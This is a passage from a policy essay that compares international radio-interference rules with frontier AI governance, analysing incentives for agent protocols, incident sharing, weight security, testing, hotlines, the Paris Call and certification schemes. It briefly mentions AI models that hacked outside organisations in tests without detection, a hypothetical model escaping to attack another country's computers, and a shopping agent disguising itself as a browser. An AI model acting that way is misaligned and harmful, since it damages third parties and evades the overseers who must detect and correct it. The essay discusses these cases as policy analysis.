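This evidence doesn't show whether either government is above or below the 4% line. Their public statements suggest growing alarm, but they act as if they still expect to gain by staying ahead. The alarm could still be sincere, since a government in a stag hunt races when it doesn't trust the other side to cooperate.

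### How the harm differs from radio interference

A frontier AI agreement resembles the ITU's radio rules because both address a shared harm. But a race to build more capable AI lacks most of the features of radio interference that help make the ITU's rules work.

| | Mutual radio interference | A race in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| When the harm comes | As soon as both transmit | Perhaps years later, or never |
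| How large it is | Engineers can measure it | Experts disagree |
| How to undo it | Change frequency or switch off | There may be no way |
| What registration can reserve | A frequency, often with an orbital position | No scarce slot |

A breach is more tempting when the harm is delayed, because the benefits may come first. If leaders give a catastrophe half its full weight because it would probably happen after they left office, racing alone is the better choice in the first example at any risk below about 7%, instead of 4%. By contrast, a radio operator that intrudes on another's half of a band loses data the same day, while the people who chose to intrude are still running the company.

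Leaders also have difficulty learning that they have underestimated the risk. A radio operator can try the other half of the band, see its data rate fall and go back. Leaders can't try a catastrophe and then reverse it, and years without one are only weak evidence that the risk is low. If every year of racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 60% chance of getting through ten years safely, and people who had correctly warned of the 5% risk would then look foolish.

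Small breaches are especially hard to deter. A country that trained a model slightly above the agreed limit might add 0.2 to its expected payoff and a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. The added risk would lower its expected payoff by only about 0.1, so the country would still gain. It might gain from the next small breach too. The danger of a full race could therefore deter a government from openly abandoning the agreement but do little to stop it from slightly exceeding the limit.

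Radio users have been able to recover from their mistakes. Congress dealt with the American broadcasting chaos of 1926 within a year, and governments have revised the Radio Regulations for more than a century, usually after something stopped working. A loss of control over AI might be minor and leave time for new rules, as the test incidents did, but the catastrophe in the race example would leave no time to write them.

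Registering a training run would also offer much less than registering a frequency. An entry in the Master Register protects the use of a scarce frequency, but two companies can train similar models in the same month without interfering with each other. They compete for chips, electricity and researchers, but they get those on the market, and filing first wouldn't oblige a rival to give way. The filing might even help the rival by revealing how far ahead the first company was. A government would need some other benefit in return for registering its training runs.

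## AI governance tasks in which compliance would pay

A limit on training runs is hard to sustain because a government may gain by breaking it. Governing frontier AI also involves more modest tasks, such as agreeing on how AI programs identify themselves or whom to call when one goes wrong. In some of these tasks, a company or state may be worse off if it breaks the rules, as a radio user is when interference is strong. The table applies the four questions from the theory of self-enforcing agreements to five such tasks.

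| Task | Does a breach hurt the one who commits it? | Is the harm soon visible? | Does compliance earn something violators can't get? | Does the incentive survive rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common protocols for AI agents | Yes | At once | Yes, connections to other software | Largely |
| Reports of flaws and incidents | Seldom | Often not | Only inside a closed group | Poorly |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Often not | Little extra | Yes, rivalry strengthens it |
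| Shared testing methods | A little | Slowly | Only if regulators accept the results | In part |
| Emergency contact | In a crisis | In a crisis | Yes, if the rival believes the warnings | Yes, but it is fragile |

Rivals may also refuse to work together on a task because cooperation itself is dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered four dangers: joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They found research on verification and on agreed procedures less risky than sharing infrastructure or testing methods. But they didn't set out to study the benefits of cooperation, so a task they consider safe isn't necessarily one where states would keep their promises.

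### Protocols and identifiers for AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself, such as searching a company's files or booking a flight. To do this, it must exchange messages with other software. Anthropic published a common format for those messages, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, as did Alibaba and Baidu in China. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

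A developer that uses a different protocol soon regrets it, because its agents can't connect to tools built for the common one. Nobody has to detect or punish the breach. The incentive is the same as in the game of the two railways. American and Chinese developers compete fiercely, but both want their agents to work with the same tools. Common protocols therefore come closest to the self-enforcing part of the radio rules.

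The strongest objection is that a common format makes agents compatible but not safe, since an agent can use it to send a malicious instruction as easily as a harmless one. The choice of standard can also become political. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies use standard-setting to promote their own interests, citing Chinese firms' use of ITU standards in trade, though they regard such abuse as exceptional.

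Developers have less incentive to comply with rules on identifiers than with rules on formats, because an agent may gain by hiding what it is. Since 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests with a cryptographic key, so a website can check where they came from. A site could reward signing by admitting signed agents and turning other agents away, or it could use the signatures to block the agents that sign. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had posed as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. If sites block the agents that identify themselves and miss the disguised ones, honest developers lose business. Radio stations in 1906 had less reason to lie about their call letters, because they wanted ships to call them.

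### Reports of flaws and incidents

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that keeps quiet about a flaw usually suffers no direct harm and avoids embarrassment, so the incentive to share has to come from the reports it receives in return.

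Suppose that each of six companies has one incident to report in each round. Reporting costs a company 3 in embarrassment and legal risk, and each report is worth 1 to every other member. If all six report, each receives 5 and pays 3, for a total of 2. A company that stays silent while the others report gets 5. If the others then stop sharing, everyone gets 0. By the formula from the tariff game, δ, the weight a company gives to the next round, must be at least

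(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = 0.6

This assumes that the others notice the silence at once. If they take four rounds to notice, δ must be at least 0.88. Detection may well be slow, since none of the outside organisations that Anthropic's models hacked in tests had noticed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies don't make public.

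Sharing can therefore work in a small group that can exclude a member for withholding information. It is least reliable for the worst incidents, because they are the most embarrassing to report. This is the main objection to relying on the companies' self-interest. A law such as California's SB 53 can help. In force since January 2026, it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The penalty for failing to report then comes from a government, as it does when a broadcaster breaks the terms of its licence.

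Rival governments have another reason to keep software flaws secret, since they can use them to break into other people's computers. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use after an internal review. Neither government is likely to tell the other about the most useful flaws it knows of. They could more easily agree on what counts as an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition could make national reporting systems compatible, though governments would also have to decide what information to share and with whom.

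### Protection of model weights

A company that protects its model's weights badly may lose a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. This gives it a strong incentive to guard them, and competition strengthens that incentive. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds a commitment to protect the weights of the most capable models. Its first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

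Since companies would protect their weights anyway, this is mostly a case of harmony, and the commitment matters only where it requires more than they would do alone. It probably needs to require more. Suppose a theft would cost a company $1 billion in lost sales and cost everyone else $9 billion, because criminals would use the model for fraud and hacking. A security measure costs $100 million and makes theft five percentage points less likely. The company won't buy it, because it would save the company only $50 million on average, even though it would save the world, including the company, $500 million. The company may also be slow to notice a theft and learn from it, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

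The incentive to protect model weights from theft also doesn't apply to developers that publish them. Governments have conflicting interests in each other's security. The United States would like Chinese models to be secure against terrorists and criminals but not against American spies, and China presumably takes the same view of American models.

This needn't rule out all cooperation. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both sides gained from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar work on general standards for protecting weights, including ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. The companies would have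 to withhold the details of their own defences.

### Shared testing methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which took that name in late 2025, links government bodies that test AI. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early joint exercise in which the network used two members' testing software, Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Moonshot*.

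A country that uses its own methods can still test models, although others may not trust or understand its results. This is less serious than being cut off, as a developer with an incompatible protocol would be. The incentive to comply would be much stronger if regulators accepted each other's tests, because a company could then test a model once and sell it in several countries. Otherwise, shared methods save some duplicated work, but nobody has a strong reason to follow them when they are inconvenient.

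Bucknall and colleagues also found testing to be one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on. Testers look for prompts that get the best performance from a model, and those prompts can be useful to anyone. For example, telling early models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives rivals a target for developing it, and a test of hacking skills may require knowledge of a country's own weaknesses. Rivals can more safely cooperate on work such as measuring biased answers and performance in different languages, and making tests statistically reliable.

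Even so, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging general practices is less risky than testing each other's models. But the main objection to both is that two governments can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on what to do about a dangerous model.

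### Emergency contact between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, but they didn't agree on what to call the incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Donald Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". As of mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

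A government has a selfish reason to use such a channel if one of its country's models escapes and attacks computers in the other country. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the victim mistakes the attack for a deliberate one and retaliates, which would do the government 50 units of harm. A warning that the victim believes cuts that chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm by 4 units. If admitting the accident does 2 units of harm through embarrassment, the government should send the warning as long as it is at least 50% likely to be believed.

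That condition also discourages lying, because a government that passed off a deliberate attack as an accident would be less credible later, when it might badly need others to believe a warning. The arrangement survives rivalry better than a limit on training because it doesn't slow anyone's AI development. When the two presidents agreed on the channel, Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

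The record of earlier hotlines is the best reason to doubt that a channel for AI alerts would work. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. A state can refuse a call to show anger, so a channel may fail in the crisis it was meant for. Requiring technical staff on both ends to acknowledge alerts within an hour would make silence more conspicuous, but it wouldn't make anyone answer truthfully.

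### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting that produced a wider agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. It named nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. It did not include Japan's Sakana AI, which was on the Canadian list.

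The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta were also missing from the signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports criticism from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to supporting independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also commit to sharing information and building alert systems for serious incidents, but the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism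 would help".

The parties have something to gain from most of these tasks, which probably made the declaration easy to sign. But it gives signatories almost nothing that others can't have. The planned collection of test results will be open to the public, so Google and Meta can use it without signing. The text mentions that "clear incentives" can encourage safety, but doesn't provide any. A company that signs may gain some goodwill with European governments, and may lose it by later ignoring its promise, but that is a much weaker inducement than an entry in the Master Register.

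### Certifying countries

Governments could create a stronger incentive by tying compliance to trade. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose rules and supervision met a common standard. Each government would regulate its own companies. Members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to train advanced models.

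The proposal draws on existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. In May 2021, for example, American regulators found that Mexico's aviation authority didn't meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Even airlines with safe planes had good reason to press their government to improve its supervision.

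The incentive to join grows with the number of members. Suppose that meeting the standard would cost a country 4 units a year and that losing all its foreign AI markets would cost it 10. Staying out would then cost it 10 times the share of those markets that certified countries make up, so it should join once that share exceeds 40%. Below that, it does better to wait. The scheme therefore needs a few large markets to join first, and it could fail even if every country would prefer that all of them join.

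A country whose AI companies sell mainly at home might lose only 3 if it were shut out of every foreign market, which would not be enough to make it join, however many members there were. Losing access to chips as well might be enough. If that added a loss of 4, the country would lose 7s by staying out and should join once s exceeded 57%.

This depends on the country still needing foreign chips and believing that compliance would get them. Neither condition is certain for China. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thought the companies were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department tightened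 the restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

American controls on chip exports are meant to preserve a lead in AI. They give China no incentive to follow safety rules if it would face the same restrictions however carefully it regulated its companies. To create that incentive, the United States would have to promise China more chips in return for compliance, which would give up some of the lead. A government that thinks it is ahead in training frontier models is unlikely to make that trade.

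### What a register of training runs would have to offer

Some AI projects will need entries in the existing radio register. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres, and other companies have smaller plans. An administration would have to file for the frequencies these satellites use and coordinate them where the Radio Regulations require it. But the ITU's rules cover the radio links, not the models on board. They also don't cover the laser links that SpaceX plans to use for most of its data, because lasers operate at frequencies far above 3,000 GHz, where the ITU's table ends.

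A register of training runs would be a new institution, though the European Union already has something like its notification requirement. Since August 2025 a company has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ computing operations in training, or when it becomes clear that it will. Notifying brings the company extra duties and gives it no rights against others. Companies notify because the law requires it, whereas satellite operators ask their governments to file with the ITU because they want an entry in its register.

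In radio, date priority gives an operator protection it values and can lose, and other states can recognise that protection from a published record. A register of training runs would have to offer something comparable. An early date on the register would be of little use unless governments first limited total computing power for training. They could then assign shares of that computing power in order of application, but a country racing to develop AI would want to break the limit.

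Mutual recognition is more promising. A company that registered a run, accepted inspections and passed agreed tests could sell the model in every participating country without repeating the full approval process. Suppose each foreign market is worth $50 million a month, and approval takes one month with an entry in the register and three months without. An entry then saves two months, worth $100 million, in each market. If registering costs the company $300 million, including the value of what its rivals learn, it gains from an entry only if at least four countries recognise it.

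However, most countries don't require approval before a company sells an AI model, so mutual recognition would often have no delay to remove. Governments would have to require approval before they could offer an easier way to get it. Mutual recognition also gives no incentive to a developer that keeps its best model for its own use, or to an army that doesn't intend to sell one.

Legal protection could give some AI developers a reason to register. A government might limit damages for companies that registered and followed the rules, while leaving unregistered developers fully liable for any harm, including harm from internal tests. Registration would then be worth more to companies that thought an accident likely. But the reduction in liability would have to be modest, or it would weaken companies' own reasons to be careful, and it would give little incentive to a government that had ordered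 the training itself.

For hostile governments, the most valuable benefit might be protection from attack. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. They did so again in January 2026, less than eight months after fighting each other with missiles and drones. A register of data centres could similarly protect them from sabotage as long as inspections showed that their training runs stayed within agreed limits. This would matter most to governments that expect the kind of sabotage described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A government confident in its defences would gain much less and might fear that the register would help an enemy choose targets if the agreement collapsed.

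Any such register would need checks that show compliance without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues think methods for proving how much computing power a training run used are unlikely to make models more capable. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its hardware or security. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals developing such tools together might also worry that hidden flaws would let the other side fake its results. That is a reason to publish the designs and pay outsiders to look for flaws.

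### Pressure by a club

Neither certification nor a register would make compliance self-enforcing for a country that others were pressuring by controlling access to their markets and chips. That country would comply for the same reason as the tanker owners, and it would stop if it no longer needed access.

But the radio rules also depend on this kind of pressure, which governments put on operators for their own reasons. A certification scheme could likewise be self-enforcing among its members, in Telser's wider sense, if each member gained by excluding countries that didn't comply. Companies that had paid to meet the standard would lobby their governments for protection from competitors that hadn't.

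The same lobbying could turn the standard into an excuse for protectionism, as may be happening with satellites. Countries outside the club would also have reason to complain if they had no part in writing the rules. At the ITU, by contrast, each member has a vote on the radio rules it is expected to follow.

The scheme would be weakest against its most powerful members. Trager and colleagues took the Financial Action Task Force's rules on money laundering as one of their models. The Task Force suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist it in the following two years, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. An AI organisation would find it at least as hard to withdraw certification from the United States, whose companies design most of the chips the other members would need.
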